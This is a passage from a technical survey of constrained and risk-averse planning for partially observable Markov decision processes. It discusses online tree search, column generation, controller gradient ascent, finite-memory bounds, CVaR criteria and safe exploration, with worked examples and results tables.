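| Larger tunnels | 1 | 1.61 | 50% | 1.22 | 31% | 1.03 | 0% |
| Tiger | 3 | −1.69 | 75% | −2.98 | 14% | −5.75 | 0% |
| Rocksample (5,7) | 1 | 11.98 | 41% | 9.64 | 18% | 11.77 | 0% |
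| Rocksample (7,8) | 1 | 10.78 | 36% | 11.17 | 20% | 6.61 | 0% |

CGCP's average costs were close to or below the bounds, so most of these violations are permissible under the original criterion. ARCS's low reward on the last problem may be due more to its search than to the constraint. With a bound of 1,000, which excludes nothing, ARCS earned a reward of 14.9 on Rocksample (5,7) in 300 seconds, while a planner without constraints earned 23.9.

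### Continuous actions and observations

CC-POMCP needs a short list of actions and observations. If observations are continuous, no two simulations produce the same one, and the search tree never grows beyond its first level. *Online Planning for Constrained POMDPs with Continuous Spaces through Dual Ascent* (Jamgochian, Corso and Kochenderfer, 2022) addresses this with progressive widening, which adds a branch to a node only while the node has at most kNᵅ branches after N visits. With k = 2 and α = ½, a node with 100 visits has about 20 branches, and later simulations reuse them.

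Widening alone leaves each new observation node with a single simulated state, as if the agent knew the true state. The planner CPOMCPOW therefore collects weighted states at each node, and CPFT-DPW searches over approximate beliefs.

Jamgochian and colleagues also found that the search overestimated costs. In their LightDark problem, an agent unsure of its position must move towards a light to locate itself without passing a cliff just beyond it. A step of 5 is safe if the agent acts safely afterwards, but the search also averages in simulations where it did not, and so estimates the cost at 0.32, against a bound of 0.1. They added an option to pass back the lowest cost among a node's actions, which reduced the estimate to 0.00. This can underestimate the cost, because the agent may later choose a higher-cost action for its reward.

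On LightDark, CPFT-DPW achieved a reward of 51.9 with a cost of 0.044, while CPOMCPOW achieved 17.1 with a cost of 0.090. On a pursuit problem, CPOMCPOW achieved the higher reward, 24.5 compared with −0.6 for CPFT-DPW, so neither is better in general.

Long tasks remain hard because the search tree grows with every step. *Constrained Hierarchical Monte Carlo Belief-State Planning* (2023) shortens the search by choosing among options, which are ready-made low-level policies that run until a stopping condition is met. While an option runs, the agent deducts the expected cost of each step from its budget.

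### One price for the whole tree

CC-POMCP uses the same λ at every node. Stocco, Chundi and colleagues argue in *Addressing Myopic Constrained POMDP Planning with Recursive Dual Ascent* (2024) that this makes the search short-sighted. In their example, a high λ leads the search to a cautious path with a low reward, and a low λ leads it to a path that breaks the bound. The search never explores a third path, which needs a bold first action and a careful second one.

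Whether this is a mistake depends on the criterion. Suppose the cautious path has a reward of 2 and no cost, the bold path has a reward of 10 and a cost of 2, and the third path has a reward of 5 and a cost of 1, which is the bound. No λ makes the third path the best, but choosing between the other two with a fair coin toss gives an expected reward of 6 at an expected cost of 1. Ignoring the third path is therefore correct under a limit on expected cost. If its reward were 7, some values of λ would select it. A single λ is thus enough in theory, though a search with little time may not find it. The third path is easier to justify if the agent should stay within the bound on every branch.

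Stocco and colleagues give each node its own λ, which starts at its parent's λ and then rises or falls according to the budget left at that node. They compute this budget with the same formula as Ho and colleagues, and note that their method could plan for recursive constraints.

The results fit this reading. On the Tiger problem, where an agent listens before opening one of two doors, local penalty weights reduced the share of runs that exceeded the budget from 59% to 27%, but also lowered the reward from −4.83 to −16.17. The original algorithm already met the expected-cost limit, with an average cost of 0.66 against a bound of 0.9. On LightDark, violations fell from 10% to 2% with little change in reward. On a carbon-storage problem that allowed no leaks, 80% of runs leaked with a single penalty weight and 90% with local weights, although each method had only ten runs.

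### Computing at run time or checking in advance

Online search avoids several weaknesses of the 2017 controllers. An agent that observes its state can keep exact counts, so it does not lose evidence by replacing its posterior with a nearby one. It also does not need a set of beliefs sampled in advance, and it concentrates its computation on situations it has reached.

With online search, the designer no longer has the finite policy that made exact checking before deployment possible. An online agent's behaviour depends on its whole history, the random draws in its search and the time available, so the designer can only estimate its cost from complete trial runs. At two seconds per search, repeating the 2017 cliff test, with its 200 trials of 2,000 steps, would take more than nine days on one processor for one bound in one environment.

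The bound is also least reliable when search time is short. Jamgochian and colleagues concede that CC-POMCP satisfies constraints only in the limit, and that progressive widening can miss high-cost parts of the tree. *Anytime Probabilistically Constrained Provably Convergent Online Belief Space Planning* (2024) enforces constraints on probability more strictly, deleting an action as soon as a sampled belief violates the constraint. The tree therefore contains only actions that pass the sampled test whenever the search stops.

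Other planners do part of the computation before deployment. Parthasarathy, Kontes and colleagues (2023) train a cost predictor offline in *C-MCTS* and use it to cut unsafe branches from the online search tree. They report higher rewards than earlier methods, and fewer violations when the simulator differs from the real environment. *ConstrainedZero* (2024) trains neural networks to estimate value and the probability of failure, and uses them to guide the search. A designer can test such a predictor in advance, but its accuracy alone does not determine the expected cost of the agent that searches with it.

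## Optimising finite-state controllers directly, 2018–2026

CALP and CBRL-ALP first set the controller's memory to a fixed set of beliefs, then choose its actions with a linear program. If the set is poor, the linear program cannot improve it and may estimate the cost incorrectly. Other planners search over complete policies or controllers and evaluate each candidate on the original problem.

### Column generation

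In CGCP, the planner that Walraven and Spaan compared with CALP, the linear program chooses the probability xⱼ of following each policy j, which has expected reward Rⱼ and expected cost Cⱼ:

> maximise Σⱼ xⱼ Rⱼ
>
> subject to Σⱼ xⱼ Cⱼ ≤ c, Σⱼ xⱼ = 1, and xⱼ ≥ 0.

A POMDP has far too many policies to list, so the planner starts with a few and adds others as needed:

1. Solve the program for the policies found so far. Its dual gives the price λ of a unit of cost and a second number ν, the price of the condition that the probabilities sum to 1.
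2. Solve the POMDP without a cost bound, with R − λC as the reward.
3. If the best policy's penalised value is above ν, add the policy and return to step 1. Otherwise stop, because no other policy can improve the mixture.

In each round, the best penalised value plus λc is an upper bound on the optimum.

The search needs only two rounds for the rover with the camera from the CALP example. Crossing after a report of firm ground earns 1 more than the detour on average but has a cost of 1.6, and the cost bound is 0.24. The search can start with the policy of always taking the detour, which earns 6 at no cost, so λ is 0 and ν is 6. With λ at 0, the best policy crosses after every report of firm ground, earning 6.5 at a cost of 0.8. The program then gives this policy probability 0.3, which yields 6.15 and raises λ to 0.625. At this λ, crossing after a report of firm ground is worth exactly as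 much as the detour, so the search stops. CALP reached the same optimum only by lowering its bound or adding beliefs.

For step 2, Walraven and Spaan use a point-based algorithm and convert its approximate solution into a policy graph, which they can evaluate efficiently. The costs in the program are therefore those of the policies the agent will follow. If the solver misses a better policy, the search may stop too early, but the mixture still meets the bound to the extent that the evaluation is accurate. As in CPBVI, the mixture needs at most two policies, so the result is a single controller that contains both graphs and chooses its starting node at random.

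The method also handles several independent agents that share one limit. In *Bounding the Probability of Resource Constraint Violations in Multi-Agent MDPs*, De Nijs, Walraven and colleagues adapt Yost and Washburn's 2000 algorithm and keep a separate set of policies for each agent. Ten rovers with 100 states each have 10²⁰ joint states, but step 2 solves only ten 100-state problems, all with the same Lagrange multiplier for the shared limit.

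### Gradient ascent on the controller

*Scalable Gradient Ascent for Controllers in Constrained POMDPs* (Wray and Czuprynski, 2022) instead adjusts the probabilities in a controller with a fixed number of nodes. In node x, the controller takes action a with probability ψ(a | x). After observation o, it moves to the next node x′ with probability η(x′ | x, a, o). The controller's expected reward J_R and expected cost J_C follow from linear equations over nodes and states, as in CALP's exact evaluation. The method seeks to maximise J_R while keeping J_C at or below the limit c.

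The gradient shows how J_R responds to each probability. For the action probabilities it is

> ∂J_R / ∂ψ(a | x) = Σₛ y(x, s) Q(x, s, a),

where y(x, s) is the expected discounted number of visits to node x in state s, and Q(x, s, a) is the expected total reward for taking a there and following the controller afterwards. The gradient for η has a similar form. After each step uphill, a projection replaces the result with a nearby set of valid probabilities that meets the cost bound.

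The projection is the hard step because J_C depends on products of probabilities over many steps. The set of admissible controllers can therefore have a complicated shape, and finding its nearest member is a nonlinear problem. Wray and Czuprynski define an optimal and an approximate projection, and prove results about their correctness and the algorithm's convergence. They also formulate the search as a nonlinear program.

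They assume known transition probabilities, but a designer could average the gradient over a prior. For example, the earlier two-node rover crosses the slope in Bold, takes the detour in Cautious, and stays in Bold after a slip with probability q. Under a uniform prior over the slip probability, with γ = 0.9, the controller with q = 0 earns 58.25 and has 0.83 expected discounted slips. The gradient there is 0.48, so a step of size 1 moves q to 0.48 and raises the expected discounted slips to 1.34. If the limit on expected discounted slips is 1, the projection moves q back to about 0.22. Further steps end at the same point.

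Without the cost bound, the best q is about 0.30, which yields 58.33. Ignoring some slips helps because a single slip is weak evidence of a bad slope. The earlier CBRL-ALP controller with three posteriors yielded 60.5, more than any choice of q can.

Gradient ascent can also stop at a poor local optimum. If two nodes have identical probabilities and the agent is equally likely to start in either, the gradient changes both in the same way, so the controller never uses its memory. The textbook chapter *Controller Abstractions* nevertheless notes that controllers can scale better than methods that enumerate beliefs.

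Helmeczi, Kavaklioglu and Cevik (2022), in *Linear programming-based solution methods for constrained partially observable Markov decision processes*, describe Wray and Czuprynski's application, a home healthcare robot that incurs extra costs in certain rooms. Helmeczi and colleagues list gradient ascent and column generation among the methods that do not guarantee a policy within the bound, and note that users often stop such algorithms before they converge. They list CPBVI as having this guarantee, although Kim and colleagues warned that it can exceed the bound.

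The objection of Ho and colleagues to plans that knowingly enter a rocky tunnel applies to both planners.

### Grids and policies without coins

Helmeczi and colleagues use a method similar to CALP. They solve a linear program over a grid of beliefs and use an iterative procedure to find the transition probabilities between grid points. They adapted six standard POMDPs to include costs, partly to compare their method with CALP, and solved them for finite and infinite horizons with several budgets.

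Regular grids grow quickly with the number of states, so the linear program soon becomes large. It has a variable for each pair of grid point and action, repeated for every time step if the horizon is finite.

Some of the policies that Helmeczi and colleagues simulated exceeded the cost bound, as Poupart and colleagues had found with CALP. The finished policy therefore still needs to be checked, even when the grid is spread over all beliefs. CALP's exact evaluation and its search for a lower artificial bound could be used here too.

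The study also examines policies that never randomise, since doctors, for example, generally cannot choose a treatment at random. Requiring a single action at each belief turns the linear program into a mixed-integer one. In most of the finite-horizon problems, this requirement hardly changed the reward but greatly increased the computing time. With an infinite horizon, it tended to lower the reward but barely changed the computing time.

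The one-state example from the start suggests why. Its best randomised policy earns 52. A deterministic policy that can depend on time can take the risky action four times and then stop, which earns 47.5. A deterministic policy that must take the same action at every step has to choose the safe action and earns 20. A finite-horizon policy can switch actions over time, but the program then needs binary variables for every step.

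### Learning with a short window of history

All these planners are given the transition probabilities. Zaccaria, Jordan and colleagues (2026), in *Finite-Time Guarantees for Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability*, keep the cost constraint but let the agent learn by interacting with an environment whose model is unknown. Their policies depend only on the last l actions and l + 1 observations. Such a policy is a finite-state controller whose nodes are the possible windows of recent actions and observations, with the oldest entry dropped at each step.

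They make two main assumptions. The first is uniform filter stability. When two agents with different beliefs take the same action and receive the same observation, the total variation distance between their beliefs (half the L1 distance) must shrink to at most 1 − κ times its previous value, for some κ between 0 and 1. The second assumption is that the cost bound has some slack τ.

If rewards and costs per step lie between 0 and 1, treating windows as visible states changes the value of any window policy by at most

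> δ(l) = 2(1 − κ)ˡ / (1 − γ)².

A policy that meets the lowered bound c′ = c − δ(l) in the window model therefore also meets c in the original problem. The window model's guaranteed slack is then τ′ = τ − 2δ(l), which must be positive.

Each round of the algorithm has three steps:

1. Estimate the current policy's values from trajectories in the original problem.
2. Multiply the probability of each action by the exponential of a small multiple of its penalised value, and rescale.
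3. Raise λ if the estimated cost exceeds c′, and lower it otherwise, keeping it between 0 and 2 / ((1 − γ)τ′).

After K rounds, the amount by which the average cost of the policies exceeds c is at most

> 2(τ′ + 1)δ_est + [(1 − γ)τ′ + 2] / (1 − γ)² × √(2 ln |A| / K) + 2[1 + (1 − γ)c′] / ((1 − γ)√K),

where δ_est is the error of the value estimates. The bound on the average loss of reward has terms of the same kind, plus 2δ(l) + 2δ(l) / ((1 − γ)τ′) for the limited window. Zaccaria and colleagues believe these are the first finite-time guarantees for constrained POMDPs to cover reward and cost together when the agent has to learn.

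The guarantees apply to averages over all K policies. Any single policy, including the last, may exceed the bound, and so may the behaviour during learning. An agent can obtain the average performance by drawing one of the K policies at random before each run.

For a fixed window, the number of interactions needed grows roughly as 1/ε⁴, where ε is the permitted error minus the minimum error the window imposes. This rate holds only if the agent keeps exploring all windows and actions, which Zaccaria and colleagues assume without proof.

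They tested the algorithm on a 7 × 7 grid with four moves, five possible observations, γ = 0.9 and a cost bound of 0.692. Each step in an unsafe cell has a cost of 1, and each step at the goal gives a reward of 1. The table shows the results after 10,000 rounds with exact values from the window model.

| Window length l | Average reward | Cost above the bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.599 | 0.682 |
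| 1 | 1.885 | 0.541 |
| 2 | 2.750 | 0.331 |
| 3 | 3.175 | 0.299 |
| 4 | 3.329 | 0.237 |

Longer windows helped, but even with the longest, the cost exceeded the bound by about a third. A reference planner that knew the model and tracked the full belief earned a higher reward, 3.426, at a cost of 0.684. Zaccaria and colleagues did not lower the bound in these runs, because they did not know κ. When they lowered it for l = 3, both cost and reward fell.

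The theoretical limits are much looser than these results. For l = 3, the slack was about 0.475. Even with exact values and a window that loses no information, the theorem would allow an average excess of 3.6 after 10,000 rounds. With κ = ½, the window term falls below 1 only when l reaches 8, and at that length five observations and four actions give about 128 billion full windows.

### What B bits of memory can achieve

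A window is only one way to use a limited memory. Kutay, Eryilmaz and Shroff (2026), in *Finite-Memory Control of POMDPs*, study the loss that no design can avoid. They assume a known model and no cost bound. A B-bit controller has at most 2ᴮ memory states, and it also sees the current observation when it acts. The smallest optimality gap is

> D(B) = V* − V*(B),

where V* is the optimal value with unlimited memory and V*(B) is the best value, or least upper bound, for B-bit controllers.

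To bound D(B) from below, they label some of the beliefs that may occur at a time t, using N labels. For any given observation, different labels must require different actions, and every wrong action must lose at least η. They call such a labelling a decision witness. Let E be the event that the agent has a labelled belief and receives one of the observations that the labelling covers. Every B-bit controller then loses at least

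> γᵗ η P(E) × (H − I − 1) / log₂ N,

or nothing if this is negative. H is the uncertainty about the label, in bits, given the observation and E. I is the most information about the label that any summary of the history with 2ᴮ values could add.

In their tracking example, this kind of argument gives the exact gap. An object moves around a circle of M positions, and the agent earns 1 whenever it names the current position. With probability q the sensor reports the position, and otherwise only the last movement. If 2ᴮ divides M, then

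> D(B) = γ(1 − q) / (1 − γ) × (1 − 2ᴮ / M).

With M = 64, γ = 0.9 and q = 0.1, four bits of memory lose 6.1 out of a possible 10, five bits lose 4.05, and six bits lose nothing. The proof replaces the general information inequality with a direct count of the positions the memory can distinguish.

The general inequality is much weaker when there are few actions. Different labels require different actions, so the number of labels, N, cannot exceed the number of actions. If there are at least half as many memory states as labels, a summary can divide the labels among the states so that no state has more than two. At most one bit of uncertainty then remains, and the inequality gives a loss of zero. With two actions, as in the chain or the cart-pole, this happens for every controller. With four, as in the maze, the inequality can give a positive loss only for a controller with no memory.

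Kutay and colleagues do not extend the bound to cost constraints, but doing so takes only one step. Let λ* be the optimal Lagrange multiplier for the cost constraint, and let the penalised value be the value under reward R − λ*C. A B-bit controller that meets the cost bound c has value at most λ*c plus the best penalised value of any B-bit controller. Without a memory limit, the constrained optimum equals λ*c plus the best penalised value. The memory limit therefore loses at least D(B), the gap for the penalised problem. With this multiplier, however, the agent is often indifferent between two actions, as in the one-state example. The loss η from choosing one over the other is then zero, so a decision witness cannot use such beliefs.

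Kutay and colleagues also propose RECAP, a method for choosing the memory states. It selects representative beliefs from simulations by weighing their distance from the other simulated beliefs, the error after an update, and the value lost through wrong actions. CBRL-ALP, by contrast, takes its posteriors from a random run without considering which differences affect decisions. On 11 benchmarks with two to four bits, RECAP was best or tied for best on nine and second on the other two. On one four-bit grid problem it earned 3.71, compared with 1.48 for the next-best method and 3.73 for a planner with the full belief.

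The main upper bound on RECAP's loss does not cover these tests. RECAP mixes a fixed distribution into each belief before applying an observation, and that distribution had a weight of 2% in the experiments. At this weight, the bound's stability condition requires a discount factor below about 0.01.

### Memory for a posterior over θ

A fixed, unknown θ violates the filter-stability assumption of Zaccaria and colleagues. Suppose a rover's slip probability is either 0.2 or 0.6. A rover that has made many successful crossings is almost certain of 0.2, and one that has slipped many times is almost certain of 0.6. One more shared observation barely changes either belief, so the distance between the beliefs stays close to 1 and no positive κ satisfies the assumption. The theorem therefore does not guarantee that a longer window will approach the optimum.

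A short window can also keep misleading the rover. If the true slip probability is 0.2, two or more of the last four crossings are slips 18% of the time. A rover that started with equal probabilities for 0.2 and 0.6 then considers 0.6 more likely. The 18% doesn't fall as the rover keeps driving, whereas an exact learner would become more and more certain of 0.2. If the rover responds with four detours, the window contains no crossings and the rover returns to its prior.

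Zaccaria and colleagues handle unknown transition probabilities, but their method learns over many training runs in the same environment. The Bayesian agent in the 2017 paper has only one run, so it has to keep the evidence in its memory. Drawing a new θ for each training run would make θ part of the hidden state, and the assumption would fail again.

D(B) is still well defined if θ takes finitely many values, but the lower bound leaves out much of the difficulty. It compares the controller with any summary of the complete history, while a real controller has to update its memory one step at a time. For example, one bit can record whether the rover should cross, but the rover also has to remember the evidence to know when to change that bit.

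In the closest example by Kutay and colleagues, the agent must identify a hidden source that emits ones with an unknown probability. With 16 candidate sources and one bit of memory, their lower bound on the loss is positive only if the agent can collect more than 3,700 observations from the same source. At γ = 0.99, discounting then reduces the bound to less than 10⁻¹⁶ of a single reward, so it doesn't show how much a one-bit controller actually loses.

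In another of their examples, which is more useful for design, the agent guesses a hidden binary label from noisy bits. The label changes from time to time, and the agent sees how many steps have passed since the last change. A controller that counts the ones is exactly optimal with 2ᴮ memory states, while a window of the last B bits is not. For instance, a three-bit window can't distinguish 0000001 from 1110001 because both end in 001, but the first contains one 1 and the second contains four, so the best guesses differ.

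Dirichlet counts store evidence in the same way and need little space. For up to 50 observations, the possible posteriors over one slip probability fit into 11 bits. Two unknown probabilities need 19 bits and four need 31. But a linear program needs separate variables for each combination of counts, so planning is a much greater obstacle than storage. The 2017 controllers for the chain used about 50 posteriors, which fit into six bits.

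## Tail risk and safety during learning, 2010–2026

Suppose that in the earlier soil example, firm soil has a probability of 0.9, and a policy incurs a cost of 0 on firm soil and 40 on loose soil. Its expected cost is 4, which meets a bound of 5, but the rover incurs a cost of 40 in the worst tenth of cases.

The conditional value at risk (CVaR) measures this part of the distribution by averaging the outcome over the worst α share of cases. In the example, the CVaR of the cost is 40 for α = 0.1, 20 for α = 0.2, and 4 for α = 1, where it equals the expected cost. If the designer instead requires the CVaR at α = 0.1 to be at most 5, the rover can follow this policy with probability at most 1/8 and must otherwise follow one that has zero cost.

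The main argument for expected cost is that it is easy to compute, because the expected costs of the steps add up to the expected total. Adding up each step's cost in its worst tenth of runs does not give the total cost in the worst tenth of runs, because the steps rarely all go badly in the same run.

A hard limit on the actual cost of every run would be safer but often leaves the agent with nothing it is allowed to do. A rover that must never slip cannot try a sandy slope, however likely the soil is to be good. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, reject a requirement of certain safety because in most environments some unlucky sequence of events can break the system. A bound on expected cost can also be strict. With the disaster costs Poupart and colleagues recommend, a bound of 0.01 limits the probability of disaster to 1%.

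### Percentile criteria

An early alternative was to judge a policy by a percentile of its expected return across possible environments. Delage and Mannor (2010), in *Percentile Optimization for Markov Decision Processes with Parameter Uncertainty*, look for the policy with the highest level of expected return that it meets or exceeds in a chosen share of those environments, such as 90% under the designer's distribution.

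In the soil example, a 90% criterion gives a cost of 0 because the policy costs nothing on firm soil, and it would still give 0 if loose soil cost 4,000. A 95% criterion gives 40. A percentile shows where the bad cases begin but not how bad they get, while CVaR averages their costs.

Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2021), in *Risk-Averse Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning*, point out that earlier methods for protecting against an unfavourable environment use the policy's expected return in each environment, which averages out chance variation between runs. Moldovan and Abbeel note that Delage and Mannor's 2007 safe-exploration method gives accurate guarantees only if the uncertainty about the transitions is small.

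### Keeping a way back

Most exploration methods assume that an agent can eventually get from any state to any other, so no mistake is permanent. This assumption fails when a helicopter crashes or a rover gets stuck at the bottom of a crater. Moldovan and Abbeel define safety as the ability to return. They call a policy δ-safe if, when the agent is recalled at a random time, a return policy brings it home with probability at least δ, averaged over both the prior and random outcomes.

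The agent has to choose its return policy without knowing the environment. Suppose the way back from a valley leads either up or left, with equal probability, and the agent cannot tell which. Entering the valley is then unsafe, even though a way back exists in both environments.

Deciding whether any δ-safe policy exists is NP-hard in general. Planning with the average transition probabilities would be easy, but it can overestimate safety. Suppose a rover considers driving into a hollow whose only exit leads over a square of unknown height. Five heights are equally likely, and the rover can climb only four of them, so its true probability of return is 0.8. In the average model, each attempt succeeds with probability 0.8 regardless of earlier failures, so a rover that keeps trying appears certain to return.

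Moldovan and Abbeel keep the average model but add a penalty for uncertainty to each action:

> σ(s, a) = Σₛ′ E[min(0, θ(s, a, s′) − θ̄(s, a, s′))],

where θ is the unknown transition probability and θ̄ is its current average. They prove that the penalised value never exceeds the true probability of return. In the hollow, the penalty is −0.32 per attempt, so the value v satisfies v = −0.32 + 0.8 + 0.2v, which gives 0.6. The method therefore assumes a 40% chance of getting stuck when the true chance is 20%. In their own grid experiments, too, the penalty was twice as large as necessary.

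The planner then works in two steps:

1. Solve an ordinary MDP for the return policy with the highest penalised value from each state.
2. Solve a CMDP for the exploration policy that collects the most reward, including a bonus for visiting unknown places, while keeping a lower bound on the probability of return at or above δ.

The second step uses the linear program over occupancies, with the probability of losing the ability to return in place of cost. Its solutions often randomise between actions, which made the agent wander. Moldovan and Abbeel therefore choose the safest action among those with positive probability in the solution.

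A simulated rover explored a 2 by 1 km map of Martian terrain, divided into squares of 20 by 20 metres. The rover could climb slopes of up to 5 degrees and descend slopes of up to 45 degrees, so it could easily enter craters that it could not leave. The table shows how much the rover reduced its uncertainty about the terrain's height, measured by the entropy of the height map, in 15,000 steps.

| Safety level δ | Reduction in entropy | Planning time per step, seconds |
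|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 7,680 | 5.86 |
| 0.90 | 12,660 | 10.94 |
| 0.70 | 35,975 | 4.57 |
| No constraint | 3,214 | 1.62 |

The unconstrained rover learned least because it soon got stuck in a crater. A rover with a constraint of 0.98 computed with the average model did just as badly. The comparison gives one result per level, so it does not show how much luck contributed.

Moldovan and Abbeel's published algorithm replans after every move and treats the current position as the new home, so the level δ applies to each plan separately. A rover that accepts a 2% risk in each of many plans can have a much larger risk over the whole mission, and they give no limit for that larger risk.

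### The worst share of all runs

Rigter and colleagues apply CVaR to the total return in the hyper-state problem, where the state includes the agent's belief. The distribution of this return reflects both random outcomes and the agent's uncertainty about the environment.

The CVaR over all runs can differ from a criterion that first averages the cost within each environment. Suppose the rover gets stuck on loose soil only half the time, at a cost of 40. Loose soil still has a probability of 0.1, so the rover gets stuck in 5% of all runs, and the CVaR over all runs at α = 0.05 is 40. The criterion that first averages the cost for each type of soil gives 20, because it combines the loose-soil runs in which the rover gets stuck with those in which it doesn't.

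CVaR can also be interpreted as a game in which an adversary makes bad outcomes more likely, but can multiply the probability of any complete run by at most 1/α. Rigter and colleagues prove that the adversary can split this factor between the prior and the transitions. In the example, α = 0.05, so the total factor is 20. The adversary multiplies the prior probability of loose soil by 10 and the probability of getting stuck on it by 2, which makes a cost of 40 certain.

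The planner keeps track of the adversary's remaining budget with a number y, which starts at α. The value of the game is

> V(s, b, y) = maxₐ { R(s, a) + min_ξ Σₛ′ ξ(s′) P(s′ | s, b, a) V(s′, b′, y ξ(s′)) },

where ξ(s′) is the factor by which the adversary multiplies the probability of s′. Each factor must lie between 0 and 1/y, and the changed probabilities must still sum to 1. A factor of 2 doubles y and so halves the largest factor available later. Once y reaches 1, the adversary can no longer change anything.

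The RA-BAMCP algorithm solves this game approximately by searching a tree whose layers alternate between the agent's actions, the adversary's choices and chance. The adversary has infinitely many choices, so the search adds them gradually, using a statistical model of earlier results to predict which would hurt the agent most.

RA-BAMCP has to compute a posterior at each new chance node because the adversary needs the predicted probabilities at every node. This rules out complex priors. BAMCP, its counterpart without risk aversion, avoids computing these posteriors by drawing one environment per simulation.

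### Results in a betting game and on the road

Rigter and colleagues tested RA-BAMCP on two problems. In the first, an agent starts with 10 units of money and can bet up to 10 in each of six rounds. The average chance of winning under the prior is 10/11, but the prior gives some probability to games that the agent almost always loses. In the second, a car crosses a road network with four types of road whose travel times it must learn. Its reward is 80 for arriving, minus the time taken.

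Each of the 2,000 episodes used a new environment drawn from the prior, so the results measure the quantity that the planner optimises. The table gives the average return over the worst 3% and 20% of episodes, along with the share of worst outcomes that each risk-averse method planned for.

| Method | Betting, worst 3% | Betting, worst 20% | Driving, worst 3% | Driving, worst 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
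| RA-BAMCP | 9.98 | 20.09 | 23.51 | 27.76 |
| CVaR value iteration over hyper-states | 10.00 | 20.77 | – | – |
| CVaR value iteration with the average model | 0.00 | 19.33 | 20.65 | 20.42 |
| CVaR policy gradient | 2.90 | 19.85 | 23.92 | 24.70 |
| BAMCP, for expected return | 0.00 | 17.07 | 5.56 | 21.46 |

RA-BAMCP's clearest success was on the worst 20% of drives, where it beat the next-best method by about 3. On the worst 3%, the policy gradient method, which adjusts a policy step by step through simulated experience, did slightly better. In the betting game, the four risk-averse results for the worst 20% are too close to rank, with standard errors of about 1.

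Planning with the average model failed in the worst 3% of betting games because the average model underestimates the chance of losing repeatedly. An agent that has lost three times is probably in a game with bad odds and will probably lose again, but the average model treats each round as independent of the earlier ones.

The value iteration result of 10.00 equals the average return, and the returns did not vary, so the agent apparently never bet. The first bet had a 1 in 11 chance of losing, so even a single bet would have affected the worst 3% of outcomes. BAMCP, by contrast, averaged 59.36. Strong aversion to tail risk can therefore prevent all exploration when the agent can learn only by taking the risk.

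It need not do so if there is a safer way to get information. Suppose the rover in the soil example can test the ground at a cost of 1 and will follow the risky policy only if the ground is firm. The cost is then 1 on either soil, so the CVaR is also 1. A planner over hyper-states can find this plan because it accounts for what the test would reveal.

The reported computing times favour RA-BAMCP only for short deployments. It needed 17.9 seconds per betting episode at the 3% level, while value iteration over hyper-states took 8,620 seconds once, so value iteration would have taken less time in total after about 480 episodes. On the driving problem, 2,000 episodes of RA-BAMCP at 256 seconds each amount to almost six days, compared with about ten hours to train the policy gradient.

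Rigter and colleagues criticise earlier constrained Bayesian methods for leaving unclear how a designer should choose costs to obtain the desired risk aversion. Their own method has a related difficulty because it maximises the tail of a single return without a separate cost bound. The designer must still decide how much reward a unit of damage is worth.

### Caution that fades with data

Wang and Zhou (2025), in *Online Bayesian Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*, apply CVaR only to uncertainty about the environment. Chance within an environment still enters as an average. Their value function satisfies

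> V(s) = maxₐ CVaR_θ { R(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ θ(s, a, s′) V(s′) },

with θ distributed according to the current posterior. The equation applies CVaR again at every step, as if the environment could turn out badly in a new way each time. This makes the problem easier to solve than a CVaR of the total return, but the result no longer measures the worst share of complete runs.

For a fixed policy and a large amount of data, Wang and Zhou derive how much this criterion underestimates the true value on average. For the worst tenth of environments, each step contributes a deduction of about

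> 1.75 γ × (standard deviation of V(s′)) / √n,

where n is the number of times the agent has observed the relevant state and action. For the worst 1%, the factor is 2.67 instead of 1.75. Four times as many observations halve the deduction, so the agent becomes less cautious as it learns.

At the start of each episode, their algorithm draws several environments from the posterior, solves the equation for this sample and follows the resulting policy. It draws ten environments to plan for the worst tenth and 100 to plan for the worst 1%. The random draws also provide some exploration. On a version of the game Frozen Lake, planning for the worst half, fifth or tenth of environments led to less total loss of reward than Thompson sampling, which draws only one environment.

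In this game, the player crosses a slippery grid with holes and does not know how easily it can climb out of one. When the chance of escaping was 0.1 per attempt, planning for the worst 1% of outcomes worked best. When the chance was 0.6 or 0.8, planning for the worst 20% worked best among the levels tested, because falling in did little harm and taught the player that holes were not very dangerous. Planning for the worst 1% took 253 seconds, compared with 34 seconds for the worst 10%.

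Wang and Zhou prove that the total loss grows roughly with the square root of the number of episodes, but only for a modified algorithm with an added exploration bonus. The game has no separate cost bound, so the results show that caution can improve reward but do not test a limit on damage.

### Violations added up over many episodes

Other methods keep a separate cost bound and let the agent learn over many episodes, with a reset after each. One example is Safe PSRL, the algorithm with the shrinking margin in *Safe Posterior Sampling for Constrained MDPs with Bounded Constraint Violation*. The designer must know a number c₀ below the bound c such that, in every environment the prior allows, some policy has an expected cost of at most c₀. The designer does not have to know these policies.

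Let H be the number of steps per episode and K the number of episodes. Up to logarithmic factors, the total loss of reward compared with the optimal policy is at most of the order

> H²·⁵ √(|S|² |A| K) / (c − c₀),

so the average loss per episode tends to zero. The bound on the total cost violation does not grow with K at all.

This violation is the expected sum, over episodes, of each episode's cost minus the bound c. Episodes below the bound therefore cancel episodes above it. If the bound is 4, an agent that alternates between expected costs of 8 and 0 has no total violation after an even number of episodes, although every other episode has an expected cost of twice the bound.

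The constant is also large. In the test problem, a device chooses between two speeds for streaming media and may use the faster one for five of ten steps on average. With 11 buffer levels, c = 5 and c₀ = 1, the leading term of the violation bound is about 6 million. Over the 400,000 episodes of the test, even a device that always chose the fast speed would exceed the five-step limit by only 2 million steps in total.

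At the end of the test, the prescribed margin would still have been about 4, equal to all the available slack. The researchers multiplied the margin by 0.05 to avoid being this cautious, so the algorithm they tested was less cautious than the one in the theorem. The tested algorithm lost much less reward than DOPE, a method that needs a known safe policy, and met the bound in almost all episodes. A few early policies exceeded the bound because the penalty weight on cost starts at zero and takes time to rise.

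The agent always knew the cost of each action, as in the 2012 chain and maze tests, so the test involved no unknown hazard.

Neural networks extended constrained learning to problems with too many states for a table of counts. An early example was LAMBDA, which As and colleagues presented in *Constrained Policy Optimization via Bayesian World Models* (2022). It learns a neural model of the environment together with its uncertainty, and plans with optimistic estimates of reward and pessimistic estimates of cost. In *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) count LAMBDA among the methods that ensure safety only after learning has converged. They add that such methods can only approximate the search for the worst plausible environment, and so lose their theoretical guarantees.

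### A fallback policy

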